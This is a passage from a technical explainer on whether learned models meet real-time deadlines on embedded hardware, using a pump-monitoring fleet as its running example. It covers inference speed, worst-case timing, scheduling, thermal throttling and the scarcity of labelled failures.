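Better code can close much of the gap. MLPerf Tiny, an industry benchmark for networks on small chips, includes a network that detects faulty machines by their sound and needs about 264,000 multiplications per run. In the benchmark's early rounds, a 120 MHz microcontroller ran it in about 10 milliseconds with 8-bit numbers, or roughly five cycles per multiplication. The benchmark's image classifier took about 700 milliseconds on the same chip. Newer chips and software are faster, so these times are best treated as cautious estimates for old hardware.

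At five cycles per multiplication, Ney and Wehn's network would take 26 milliseconds, which is still slightly too long. A 240 MHz chip of the same design would take 13 milliseconds. Controllers for the whole fleet cost about 2,000 dollars, so a faster chip might be cheaper than weeks of an engineer's work on the code.

The company could also do some of the work by hand and leave less for the model to learn. Vališevskis, Okss and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Embedded Validation of Compact ML Models for Affective Touch Classification*, built a plush toy that recognises how someone is touching it. Every classifier worked from 2.5 seconds of readings on 11 channels. The most accurate one first reduced the readings to 66 quantities the researchers had defined in advance, then applied a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum for each type of touch. It took 1.4 milliseconds on a 240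 MHz microcontroller. On people left out of the training data, it scored 88% on a measure that gives each type of touch equal weight, compared with 84.5% for the best neural network.

That linear classifier is also a learned model, because its weights came from training. A similar classifier for the pump might take the RMS, the highest peak and a few other properties of each window as inputs. Even if it took twice as long on the pump's slower chip, it would use less than 3 of the 20 milliseconds.

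### Networks small enough for a microcontroller

Cao and colleagues' networks, which they call micro neural policies, are even faster. A policy is a rule that picks an action from a machine's current state. Each network has two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units. Some balance a pole on a moving cart and others fly a small four-rotor drone, and they must choose an action 50 or 100 times a second.

One inference took between 10 and 259 microseconds, depending on the size of the network. Even the slowest network used less than 2.6% of the time between decisions, and the timing barely varied from run to run. The networks used 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of permanent memory and at most 304 bytes of working memory. On the pump's chip, the slowest network would take about 0.28 milliseconds. The RMS takes less time, but both are so far below 20 milliseconds that speed would be no reason to prefer either.

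The networks can be this small partly because other parts of the machine already handle perception. The drone network receives 12 numbers that describe the drone's position, angles and speeds. Wellons's two-number driver had the same advantage because it received exact distances to the walls. π0, by contrast, has to work out where things are from three camera images.

Small networks are also hard to train. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. Cao and colleagues used this method, with safety limits added, on networks of the same sizes, but it never produced a drone controller that passed their safety check. They had much more success with an evolution strategy, which makes many random variations of the weights, runs each one in simulation and shifts the weights towards the variations that did best. They then tested the result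 on new simulated situations, added any it failed to the training set and repeated the process. Seven out of ten drone networks trained this way passed, and those that failed were all among the smallest.

Most of the computation moved from the device to training. The cart networks took one to four hours to train and the drone networks could take more than ten, on a cluster with up to 1,000 processor cores. That training could be worthwhile for a company that will install the same controller on thousands of machines.

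The best evolved networks also worked on real hardware. One balanced the pole, and another, running on the drone's own 180 MHz microcontroller, flew the drone through a series of target positions. An alternative design, in which the network only corrected a classical controller, crashed the drone at both control rates. Cao and colleagues blame the classical part, which relied on an inaccurate model of the drone. These flights are a small sample, but they show that a learned controller can control a real machine within a tight time limit on a cheap chip.

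### When the hand-written method is the slow one

Learning can also speed up a slow program. Model predictive control is a classical method in which the controller computes the best sequence of actions for the next few moments, carries out the first one and then starts again. It can handle limits on motors and joints, but solving a difficult optimisation problem at every step takes time.

*An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a pendulum that hangs from a motorised horizontal arm. The controller has to swing the pendulum upright as quickly as possible and keep it there. It plans 60 steps of 30 milliseconds each, so ideally it would finish a new plan every 30 milliseconds. On a laptop, each plan took 114 milliseconds on average and 733 milliseconds in the worst case, so the controller could reliably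 make only 1.36 decisions a second.

The researchers therefore ran the optimiser in advance on many situations and trained a network to copy its decisions. The network has three layers of 512 units, and a filter after the last layer keeps the output within safe limits. On the same laptop's ordinary processor, the slowest run took 10.6 milliseconds, which raised the reliable rate to 94.6 Hz. Using the laptop's graphics processor raised the rate to 1,002 Hz.

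In 1,000 simulated trials from random starting positions, the network got the pendulum upright in 95.7% of cases and the optimiser in 95.8%. The median swing took 1.62 seconds with the network and 1.35 with the optimiser, so the network lost some of the quality that the optimiser was meant to provide. The simulation gave the optimiser as much computing time as it needed. On the real pendulum, the network ran at 250 Hz and got the pendulum upright, although the motor command oscillated near the upright position.

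The roofline estimate is least useful for very small models such as this network. It has about 530,000 weights, which a typical laptop could read from memory in a small fraction of a millisecond, yet the average run took 4.8 milliseconds. Most of that time probably went to calling the software and applying the safety filter, a fixed overhead that can only be found by measuring it.

The pendulum project also had plenty of labels, because the optimiser supplied the correct action for every situation the researchers gave it. They collected nearly 1.2 million examples. The pump company has no comparable way to find out whether a given vibration will lead to a bearing failure.

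In these cases, the limit on speed comes from the size of the model rather than from machine learning in general, so the complaint that "machine learning is too slow" is too broad. π0 has more than a million times as many weights as the largest of Cao and colleagues' networks. A learned model is slow because of the number of bytes it reads and multiplications it does, and training has little effect on either once the size is fixed.

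### What it costs to speed up a large model

When a job needs a large model, an engineer can try to make it run faster. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Inference Optimisations Survive the Closed Loop?*, tested several common methods on SmolVLA, a compact vision-language-action model. Like π0, SmolVLA has an action part that predicts a sequence of movements and refines it in several passes. The researchers ran 50 simulated attempts at moving objects with each setting.

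The first method was to use fewer passes. Cutting them from ten to two reduced the time per inference on a PC from 400 to 145 milliseconds. The second was to carry out more of each predicted sequence before taking new images and running the model again. The results on the PC were:

| Refinement passes | Movements carried out per inference | Success rate | Average time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
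| 10 | 1 | 72% | 90.8 s |
| 2 | 1 | 72% | 46.8 s |
| 2 | 20 | 76% | 29.6 s |
| 2 | 50 | 56% | 34.4 s |

Using two passes instead of ten doesn't appear to lower the success rate here, but 50 attempts can't rule out a moderate drop. With 36 successes in 50, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%. A robot that fails one task in three instead of one in four could easily produce the same results.

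Making 20 movements per inference also seems safe for these tasks, but 50 is probably too many. While the robot works through a sequence, it doesn't react to changes since the last images. If it made 20 movements a second, a sequence of 50 would leave it unable to correct a slipping object for two and a half seconds. The longest sequences didn't save time overall, perhaps because failed attempts continued until the simulation stopped them.

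A robot can also avoid pausing by starting the next inference before it finishes the current sequence. Jung and colleagues tested this with four models in 43,200 simulated attempts, starting each inference when between 10% and 50% of the sequence remained. An earlier start left more movements to make during inference, so the robot could make them in quicker succession, and attempts finished up to 3.9 times as fast. But the robot was then acting on older images, and success fell by as much as 56 percentage points. On the desktop processor, the two least affected models lost 15 to 20 points and the other two lost 31 to 49. The loss depends heavily on the model, so a setting that is safe for one robot may not suit another.

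A third method, quantisation, stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but can slow inference. By the roofline formula, storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 should nearly halve the inference time if reading the weights sets that time. But when Huang and colleagues tested quantisation on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, storing the language model's weights in 8 bits cut the memory for all the weights by 24% and slowed inference from 825 to 882 milliseconds. A mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit weights saved 35% of the memory and took 1,013 milliseconds.

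The likely reason is that their software converted the weights back to 16 bits before every multiplication, which added work. On the PC, though, the same 8-bit language weights reduced the average time from 185 to 164 milliseconds. Huixi wrote code for its own chip that converts the weights during the multiplication, and one frequent operation in π0.5 became 1.69 times as fast. Quantisation can therefore save time only if the software and chip can use the smaller numbers efficiently. Huixi kept the other numbers in the calculation at 16 bits because reducing them to 8 bits noticeably lowered the success rate.

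Huixi also designed its own model, RhinoVLA, to need less computation. It turns each camera image into 64 tokens, compared with 256 for π0.5, which reduces the arithmetic in the language part of the model. RhinoVLA runs at 11.7 Hz on Huixi's chip and succeeded in 94.1% of a standard set of simulated tasks, compared with 96.9% for π0.5. Its failure rate is nearly twice as high, at 5.9% instead of 3.1%, although Huixi calls the results comparable. Whether the difference matters depends on how serious a failure is, as with the pumps.

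Shrinking the input could speed up the pump network too. If the microcontroller dropped every second reading, Ney and Wehn's network would need about 310,000 multiplications, and at five clock cycles each it would finish in 13 milliseconds on the existing chip. But it could no longer detect vibration above 2,500 cycles a second. Early bearing damage often shows up first at high frequencies, so the company would have to test the smaller network on recordings of real faults again.

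## Making sure every deadline is met

The smaller pump network takes an estimated 13 milliseconds in a typical run, but its answer must also arrive on time when a bearing is about to seize. Engineers call a system hard real-time if a late answer counts as a failure. For such a system, they need to know the longest a run can take.

### From the average to the worst case

An engineer who times a program thousands of times can summarise the results by their mean, 99th percentile or maximum. The mean is useful for predicting battery life, but it doesn't show how many runs were late. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99 of every 100 runs finish. A pump controller that runs ten times a second and meets its deadline in 99% of runs is still late once every ten seconds on average. The maximum is the time of the slowest run in the test, but a later run could be slower.

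The worst-case execution time is a limit that no run of a program on the given hardware can exceed. Measurement alone can't establish it. A diagram in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* shows that measured times cover only part of the range of possible times, so the slowest measurement may be shorter than the true worst case. Some engineers add a safety margin of perhaps 20% to the slowest measurement. *Overview on Static Timing Analysis*, from Hamburg's technical university, calls this "highly unsafe", because nothing guarantees that the test inputs triggered the program's worst behaviour.

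The alternative is static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it and adds up the instruction times along the slowest possible path. On a simple processor, the result can be close to the slowest measured run. According to Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, the analysis becomes hard on processors with caches, pipelines or branch prediction. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Reading a number from it takes a few clock cycles, while fetching the same number from main memory can take a hundred or more. If the tool can't prove that the number will be in the cache, it has to use the slower time, so the limit it calculates may be far longer than the code ever takes to run.

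A third approach fits a statistical distribution to measured times and extrapolates from it, for example to a time that only one run in a billion should exceed. *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) warns that the extrapolation is valid only under careful assumptions about the hardware and the conditions of use. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026), which covers a classical program for matching sensor scans, reports only the slowest times observed. The program limits how much work each run can do, but that does not by itself guarantee a maximum running time.

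### Fixed arithmetic, variable time

Neural networks are well suited to deadlines in one respect. A plain feed-forward network, in which numbers pass once from input to output, does the same calculations whatever the input. The pump network would do the same number of multiplications whether the bearing was healthy or wrecked. In *Serving DNNs like Clockwork*, Gujarati, Alzayat and colleagues (2020) ran an image classifier 11 million times on an otherwise idle data-centre GPU (a graphics processor, which does many calculations in parallel). The 99.99th percentile running time was within 0.03% of the median.

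A fixed sequence of calculations also makes the worst-case running time easier to calculate. *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker, 2024) describes a compiler that sets in advance when each processor core may read the shared memory. The worst-case time for the whole network then follows from this schedule and the worst-case times of the network's parts. The hardware and the arithmetic must be predictable too. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) needed a special software library to guarantee a 100-millisecond deadline, because it was hard to predict how long ordinary floating-point calculations would take.

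Some models do a variable amount of computation. A language model generates text piece by piece until its answer is complete, and an "early-exit" network stops partway through if the input looks easy.

The running time of many classical methods varies more than that of a plain network. An optimisation solver repeats a calculation until the answer is good enough, and the number of repetitions depends on the data. This is why the pendulum optimiser's slowest plan took more than six times as long as its average one. Active-set solvers guess which limits will constrain the answer and then correct the guess. They usually work well on small and medium-sized problems, but *EIQP* (2025) points out that in theory they can need an exponential number of iterations.

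Researchers have therefore designed solvers with a certified number of iterations. In *EIQP*, this number depends only on the problem's size. The solver also detects, within the certified time, when no answer can satisfy all the limits, so a backup controller can take over. Solvers with such guarantees have usually been slower. In *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP*, Wu, Che and colleagues (2025) made their certified solver five times as fast as their previous one, which had been less efficient than a popular method without the guarantee. An engineer who chooses a classical solver over a network for its predictable timing should check that the solver has such a certificate.

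Running time can vary even when the number of instructions is fixed. When Gujarati and colleagues ran several inferences on the GPU at once, it completed up to 25% more of them per second, but the slowest took 100 times as long. The GPU and the operating system now had to schedule competing work, and the order in which they ran it varied.

### Networks in a fusion reactor's control cycle

DIII-D is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, an extremely hot electrically charged gas. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, timed eleven neural networks on one of the facility's real-time computers. In each control cycle, the computer reads the instruments, works out the state of the plasma, runs a network and sends commands to equipment such as heating beams and gas valves. The network gets only part of the cycle:

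| Task | Control cycle | Time for inference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting bursts at the plasma's edge | 2 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Controlling waves driven by fast ions | about 5 ms | 0.65 ms |
| Avoiding tearing instabilities | under 10 ms | 0.6 ms |
| Controlling disruptions at ITER, a larger reactor (anticipated) | about 15 ms | about 5 ms |
| Controlling temperature and density profiles | 20 ms | 15 ms |
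| Controlling plasma pressure | 50 ms | 0.8 ms |

A longer cycle does not reliably mean more time for inference. The pressure controller has the longest cycle but must finish its inference in 0.8 milliseconds.

Engineers have met such limits by simplifying. One DIII-D controller uses camera images of the area where the plasma's exhaust meets the wall. It processes them with a linear regression, a weighted sum of the inputs, instead of the convolutional network usually used for images. The regression is still a learned model, but it needs very little computation. Simplifying can also discard information. For the waves driven by fast ions, the system reduces a million readings a second to a thousand, even though the waves oscillate about 100,000 times a second.

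Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a GPU would remove the need for such compromises. They compared one core of a server processor with an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. Each network ran at a fixed rate for 20 seconds, usually 1,000 times a second, on made-up inputs. The response time included any delay in starting the cycle and the time to copy data in and out. The single core was faster for seven of the nine networks that could run on both. These are 99th-percentile response times for six of them, using the fastest software for the core:

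| Network's job | Parameters | One CPU core | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict edge bursts | 3,000 | 3.6 µs | 28 µs |
| Predict tearing instabilities | 12,000 | 16 µs | 97 µs |
| Fill in missing measurements | 123,000 | 21 µs | 36 µs |
| Estimate plasma profiles | 160,000 | 102 µs | 216 µs |
| Calculate a heating beam's path | 745,000 | 96 µs | 90 µs |
| Predict a particle detector's image | 1,400,000 | 203 µs | 82 µs |

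A GPU has thousands of small cores, and data centres use them fully by processing many inputs together. A controller has only one input per cycle. The processor must copy it to the GPU, launch each step of the calculation, wait, and copy the result back. For a small network, this overhead takes longer than the arithmetic, and it depends heavily on the number of steps. The tearing predictor has a tenth as many parameters as the network that fills in measurements but takes more than twice as long on the A100. The profile network consists of about a hundred small steps that run almost one after another.

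The same runs show that the maximum can be far above the 99th percentile. On the CPU core, the tearing predictor finished within 16 microseconds in 99% of cycles, but its slowest cycle took 120, still only a fifth of the 600 allowed.

### Competing programs and real-time priority

Chen and colleagues ran the profile network 20,000 times at 1,000 cycles a second while four other processes kept the same core busy. With the software that DIII-D currently uses, the network missed 19,935 deadlines, and its median response took 5.3 seconds.

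The network missed deadlines mainly because it got too little processor time. It needs about 0.3 milliseconds in each 1-millisecond cycle. If the operating system divides the core equally among five processes, the network gets only 0.2 milliseconds and falls further behind in every cycle. With one competing process it would get 0.5 milliseconds, and it missed no deadlines in that test. The network still missed 18,937 deadlines after it was moved to the A100, because the program that sent work to the GPU was waiting for the same crowded core.

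Chen and colleagues fixed the missed deadlines by changing an operating system setting to give the network real-time priority, which lets it interrupt ordinary processes whenever it has work to do. Against the same four competing processes, the network then met every deadline, and its slowest response took 0.34 milliseconds. An engineer who saw only the first result might have concluded that the network was too slow for the job.

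Giving some networks priority was less effective on a shared GPU. Chen and colleagues ran 14 networks together on the A100, at rates from 100 to 1,000 times a second. With higher priority for the networks that ran more often, 39,321 of 621,000 inferences were late. A step that has started on the GPU runs to completion, so a small urgent network can have to wait for a large one. When the networks that ran at the same rate were merged into a single program, no inferences were late. The merged program for the networks that ran most often took 823 microseconds, which fits into a 1-millisecond cycle but is about four times the 200 microseconds allowed for predicting edge bursts.

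Running each network on the hardware that suits it can cause missed deadlines. When Chen and colleagues moved the fastest networks to the CPU core and left the large ones on the GPU, one of the large networks missed 112 of 36,000 deadlines. It had missed none when all the networks ran on the GPU. The GPU now had idle moments, in which it sometimes lowered its clock speed to save power, and 104 of the misses happened at the lower speed. The times for separate networks therefore don't predict how they will behave together on a GPU. On the CPU core, where each network ran to completion before the next began, adding up the separate times predicted the 99th percentiles to within 20%.

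*DARIS* (Babaei and Chantem, 2025) takes a more relaxed approach to sharing a GPU. Its scheduler plans using each network's slowest recent run time, because worst-case estimates for shared GPUs are so pessimistic that they leave much of the hardware unused. No high-priority task missed a deadline in the main experiments, but Babaei and Chantem do not guarantee that none ever will. The lack of a guarantee is acceptable for a video service, but much less so for a pump that floods a plant if it stops late.

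### Correct answers that arrive too late

Accuracy tests can miss all of these problems. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran an image classifier on the CPU of a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer that a medical device might contain, and required an answer every 100 milliseconds. With no other work running, the classifier took 14.5 milliseconds on average. With the CPU 75% loaded, it took 73.7 milliseconds, about five times as long. When Swami added memory use, disk writes and wireless connections, the mean rose to 104 milliseconds and the 99th percentile to 165.

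The classifier's outputs didn't change, so a manufacturer that checked only accuracy would have approved it. Checking the average time could also have been misleading. At 25% load the mean was 33 milliseconds, a third of the time allowed, but the 99th percentile was already over the limit at 111 milliseconds.

On the same computer's GPU, the classifier took about 10.6 milliseconds under every load. Swami notes that the GPU version also used different software and less precise numbers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware. The study also didn't test real-time scheduling. Given the result at DIII-D, an engineer should try it before buying a different processor.

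Reserving a core for the program isn't always enough. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia researchers reserved a core for the program that launched a network on the GPU, and ran file- and memory-heavy work on the other cores. The median inference took 0.83 milliseconds, but one took 98 milliseconds, long enough for a camera that takes 60 pictures a second to deliver about six. The program still had to call the GPU's driver, and it shared the drivers, operating system and memory with the work on the other cores.

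Sinha and colleagues remove the CPU from the processing loop. The CPU sets up the program once, and from then on the GPU checks for new sensor data, runs the network and writes the result. Under the same background load, the slowest inference took at most 0.086 milliseconds longer than the fastest for each of the five networks they tested. This difference is one measure of jitter. In a system that shows live camera images on a screen, jitter fell from 4.83 to 0.66 milliseconds, and the longest delay fell from 18.8 to 13.4 milliseconds.

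The method requires fixed memory and a locked clock speed, and the camera system also used a special network card and sensor interface. Nvidia sells much of this hardware and has an interest in showing that GPUs can work without a CPU. Its tests also included a cheaper alternative, a CPU program that constantly checked whether the GPU had finished instead of waiting for a notification. On a newer embedded computer, this program performed about as well as the method on a small workload, but not on the neural networks.

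### Heat and power limits

A processor that gets too hot throttles, or lowers its clock speed, to prevent damage. In *Seeing at the Edge*, Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) ran a model that answers questions about images on a Raspberry Pi 5 with its official fan. The processor began to throttle 14 to 17 minutes into each of three half-hour sessions, so a ten-minute test would have missed the slowdown. By the end of each session, the model was producing text about 24% more slowly. When a separate accelerator chip ran the model, the speed stayed almost constant.

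Without a fan, a lighter model can cause throttling too. Marasini and Zhou (2026), in *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS*, ran an object detector on a fanless Raspberry Pi 5 and counted 1,823 throttling events in 30 minutes. The detector processed 12.3 images a second, down from 14.5 with a fan. Limiting the clock to 75% of its normal speed stopped the throttling and still gave 12.1 images a second. For a system with deadlines, a slightly slower but steady processor is usually the better choice. But these tests took place at about 23 °C. In exploratory tests at 27 °C or more, lowering the clock no longer kept the processor cool enough.

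Not every small computer overheats. In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a fanless Raspberry Pi 4 spent 30 minutes running a small network that measures cucumbers. It never exceeded 53 °C, and its inference time varied by only 1.1%. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) concludes from earlier measurements that throttling, where a computer slows down to limit heat, depends on the model, the cooling and how continuously the model runs. In one of those measurements, outdoor temperatures between 22 and 36 °C changed the number of images processed per second by up to 27.7%.

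Built-in throttling also gives little warning. *ThermE* (2026) describes a Jetson AGX Orin that ran a language model for 150 minutes at 48 °C. Throttling began only when the processor had used most of its safe temperature range, and then lowered the clock speed in steps.

A limit on electrical power can have the same effect. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, gave two networks separate halves of a Jetson Orin Nano's GPU, but they still slowed each other down. Together they brought power use close to the computer's 20-watt maximum, and its clock speed suddenly dropped to about half. On a version of the computer with a higher power limit, almost no inferences were late.

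### A timing test for the pump

These results suggest a procedure for any device with a deadline:

1. Use the hardware that will go into service, in its real enclosure and with its real cooling.
2. Time the whole path, from the sensor reading to the action.
3. Run everything else the device has to do, at its real rate, including rare jobs such as software updates.
4. Continue at the highest expected air temperature until the processor stops getting hotter, and then for much longer.
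5. Record the slowest cycle and count the missed deadlines, with a separate count for the first moments after start-up.

The separate count matters because a cold system can behave differently. In several of the DIII-D tests, networks missed deadlines only in the first 20 milliseconds. For the second step, the device can switch an output pin on and off while an external instrument records the times. *Per-Platform GPIO Overhead in Hardware-Validated Edge ML Inference Timing* (2026) found that this method has an error of about 20 microseconds on a Jetson Orin Nano and 86 on a Raspberry Pi 4. Both errors are much larger than a 3.6-microsecond inference but negligible for the pump.

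Suppose the pump's switch takes 5 milliseconds to cut the motor's power, and the microcontroller spends 4 milliseconds sending a radio message once a minute (both figures are invented). The microcontroller also interrupts its work 10,000 times a second to take a vibration reading. At 100 clock cycles each, these readings add only about 0.1 milliseconds to the network's 13. The total is usually 18.1 milliseconds, but if a radio message delays the network by the full 4 milliseconds, the total rises to 22.1 and the pump stops late. The threshold rule would need about 9.2 milliseconds even with the message.

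In an hour-long test, about nine of the network's 36,000 decisions would be late. The mean and the 99th percentile would both look fine, and the problem would show only in the slowest cycle and the count of misses. The fix is the same as at DIII-D. Giving the alarm priority over the radio makes the message wait and keeps the total at 18.1 milliseconds.

The company then has to decide how long to test the corrected version. If a program misses no deadline in $n$ independent runs, an engineer can be 95% confident that its true rate of misses is below about $3/n$. One controller makes 864,000 decisions in a day, so a day with no misses would put the rate below one in 288,000. At that rate, up to about 219,000 of the fleet's 63 billion decisions a year could still be late. Most would do no harm, because a late decision to keep running changes nothing. If the fleet makes a dozen stops a year and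 delays occur at random, the chance that any of those stops is late is below one in 24,000.

Delays may not occur at random, though. If the controller sends a radio warning as soon as vibration rises, the message will tend to coincide with the decision to stop, which could delay it. The company should therefore feed the controller recorded or simulated failures during the test, so that it makes many real stops while the warning goes out.

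## Counting the labelled examples a project can get

To train a model, the pump company needs recordings of failing bearings, and it needs separate recordings to test the model. An engineer can count how many of these recordings exist, and how quickly new ones arrive, before choosing a model.

### Plenty of readings, few failures

Each vibration sensor takes 864 million readings a day, so the fleet collects about 63 trillion a year. Nearly all of them come from healthy bearings, because only four bearings fail in that time. Routine maintenance keeps the number of failures low, but when a technician replaces a worn bearing, nobody finds out whether it would have failed the next week or lasted another year.

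Factories have the same difficulty with defective products. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) explain in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* that the end of a production line is one of the hardest places to collect examples of defects, because earlier checks have removed most defective products. Some quality tests also destroy the product, so a factory can run them only on a small sample. For example, an inspector may have to pull a weld apart to find out how strong it is.

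A company can damage parts on purpose to get labelled examples, but artificial faults may not resemble natural ones. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler et al., 2025) cites earlier work on bearings from Paderborn University, in which models trained on artificial damage did poorly on damage that developed during endurance tests.

Other failures are recorded, but for a different purpose. A log entry such as "pump 14 noisy, replaced" may be enough for the accounts department, but it does not show whether the bearing, the seal or the motor was at fault. Bassey and Fakiyesi (2026), in *Nigeria Machinery*, searched annual reports, regulators' filings and national statistics for figures on Nigerian industrial machinery. They assembled 89 usable records for 2006 to 2025, and 17 of the 28 quantities they tracked had only one record.

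A new product has no recorded failures. Records from an older version may not be an adequate substitute, because machine learning models trained on one machine, production line or factory often perform poorly on another, according to Lee, Su and colleagues (2026) in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*.

Wheat and colleagues list ten public datasets from real industrial operations, four of which have no labels. In one from a Bosch production line, about 7,000 of nearly 1.2 million examples (0.6%) are faulty. Another, from Bosch milling machines, has a higher fault rate of 4%, but only about 34 of its 851 examples are faulty. The true fault rate in milling production is lower than 4%.

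### How many faulty examples are enough

Wheat and colleagues tested 14 fault detectors on simulated data to find out whether the rate or the number of faults matters more. Each example was a point with either 2 or 10 measurements, called features. Healthy points formed three clusters, while faulty points were spread around a sphere or its ten-dimensional equivalent. The training sets had 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which between 0.05% and 20% were faulty. Each detector then scored about 41,000 new points.

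An unsupervised detector learns what healthy examples look like and flags anything unusual. A nearest-neighbour detector, for example, measures how far a new point lies from the closest healthy ones. A supervised detector learns a boundary between healthy and faulty examples from labelled examples of both. A semi-supervised detector combines the two approaches, for example by giving a supervised model the scores from several unsupervised detectors.

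The main measure was the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty example a higher fault score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing earns 50%. These are the ranges that covered 95% of the simulation runs for three of the leading detectors:

| Detector | Features | AUC with 5 faulty examples in 1,000 | AUC with 50 faulty examples in 10,000 |
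|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (unsupervised) | 2 | 97.4–98.4% | 98.1–98.5% |
| Support vector machine (supervised) | 2 | 15.5–94.8% | 97.6–98.7% |
| Nearest neighbours (unsupervised) | 10 | 95.4–97.5% | 96.9–97.4% |
| XGBOD (semi-supervised) | 10 | 87.0–96.3% | 96.7–98.1% |

With five faulty examples, the support vector machine sometimes did far worse than guessing. Unsupervised detectors did best with 20 or fewer. Detectors that learned from labelled faults improved sharply as the number of faulty examples grew, and overtook the unsupervised ones between 25 and 50, depending on the problem and the size of the training set. Wheat and colleagues put the threshold at 30 to 50. Adding healthy examples rarely made a significant difference, so the number of faults is a better guide to which kind of detector to use than the fault rate.

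The threshold is a rough guide because it comes from two artificial problems. A real fault might be much easier or harder to recognise, and a raw window of pump vibration has 1,000 readings, not ten features. The unsupervised detectors also had some help from labels. The researchers used labels to remove faulty examples from those detectors' training data and to choose their settings, which a company with no labels could not do.

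Having few faulty examples also makes it hard to tell which detector is best. In the two-feature problem with five faulty examples, the detector that looked best during development could score up to 48 percentage points lower on new data. With 50 faulty examples, the drop was at most about 4 points.

At four failures a year, the pump company would need 7.5 to 12.5 years to record 30 to 50 of them. By then it might well have replaced the pumps or the sensors. A manufacturer that monitored 10,000 pumps with the same failure rate would see 200 failures a year and record that many in two to three months. The same model could therefore be practical for the manufacturer but not for the owner of 200 pumps. Synthetic data or a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) may reduce the number of real failures needed for training, but the owner would still need some for testing.

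### One failing bearing can fill 864,000 windows

Counting every window as a separate example would overstate how much useful data the company has, because windows from the same bearing are very similar and a model trained on one of them learns little from the rest. If a bearing shakes abnormally for a full day before it seizes, it fills 864,000 windows, so four failures a year would supply about 3.5 million faulty windows.

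This similarity can also make test results misleading. Engineers normally train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. If they assign windows at random, windows from each bearing end up in both parts. Every bearing and its mounting produce a slightly different vibration, so a model can score well by identifying the bearing and repeating that bearing's label from training. This is a form of leakage, in which a model's test score is raised by information it won't have in use.

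Vieira and colleagues first demonstrated the problem with 48 simulated bearings, half of them faulty. Each sample had three features that indicated a fault and 48 that only identified the bearing. No model could detect faults in new bearings with more than 90.3% accuracy. But a simple model scored above that limit on new samples from the bearings it was trained on.

They then trained a neural network on real vibration recordings from the University of Ottawa and tested the same trained network in three ways. The ranges cover three ways of presenting the vibration to the network:

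| Test recordings | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Only bearings absent from training | 87–90% |
| Some training bearings included, with a more severe fault than in training | 90–94% |
| Later parts of the training recordings | 99.9–100% |

The network was the same each time, so the higher scores came entirely from the choice of test data. An engineer who saw only the last row would expect an almost perfect alarm.

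Such splits are common in published research. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults. Eight split the recordings at random, and nine split them by operating condition, such as load. Splitting by operating condition can still put the same bearing on both sides of the split. All 17 papers reported results above 97%. The remaining paper did not explain its split.

The number of different bearings also affects how well a model learns. The Paderborn data that Vieira and colleagues used contain 1,360 recordings of 17 bearings, and their best model reached an average AUC of 80% on new bearings. The Ottawa data contain only 60 recordings of 20 bearings, yet the best model reached 93%. One likely reason is that each Ottawa bearing appears both healthy and at two stages of damage, whereas each Paderborn bearing is either healthy or faulty throughout. The datasets differ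 in other ways, but a separate experiment on the Ottawa data supports this explanation. When the researchers held the total amount of training constant, models trained on more bearings did better.

The pump company should therefore count failed bearings rather than windows, and keep all the data from one pump in either the training set or the test set. After two years and eight failures, it might train on five failed pumps and test on three, but three failures are far too few to prove that an alarm is reliable.

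### False alarms when failures are rare

A model can do well on a balanced test and still raise too many false alarms. Its specificity is the share of healthy windows that it correctly passes. With a specificity of 99.9%, a controller that makes 864,000 decisions a day would raise 864 false alarms a day. If the company accepted one needless stop per pump per year, the controller could make only one such mistake in 315 million decisions, or about 3 in a billion. The company's written requirement is 20 times as strict, because it allows only ten needless stops a year across the whole fleet.

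Most alarms would be false even if the model almost never missed a failing bearing. Suppose again that each failing bearing shakes abnormally for its last day. Faulty windows then make up a share $p$ of about 0.0055% of the year's 63 billion. If the model detects 99% of them and has a specificity of 99.9%, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{failing} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99\,p}{0.99\,p + 0.001\,(1-p)} \approx 0.05$$

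About 19 alarms in 20 would be false. People who receive that many false alarms stop trusting the system, which is called alarm fatigue. Overall accuracy would not reveal the false alarms, because even a program that never raised an alarm would classify more than 99.99% of windows correctly.

The company could require several alarms in a row before stopping a pump. If the errors were independent, three consecutive healthy windows would all trigger false alarms about one time in a billion, which is within the limit of one needless stop per pump per year. But air bubbles in the liquid, for example, could disturb the vibration for much longer than 300 milliseconds and cause a run of false alarms. To find out how often this happens, the company can run the alarm on months of healthy recordings, which are essential for this test even though they may add little to training.

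Another option is to use the model for a less frequent decision. If it checked each pump once a day to help plan maintenance, it would make 73,000 decisions a year across the fleet. At 99.9% specificity, it would raise about 73 false alarms a year, few enough for a technician to investigate.

### Labels that are wrong or uncertain

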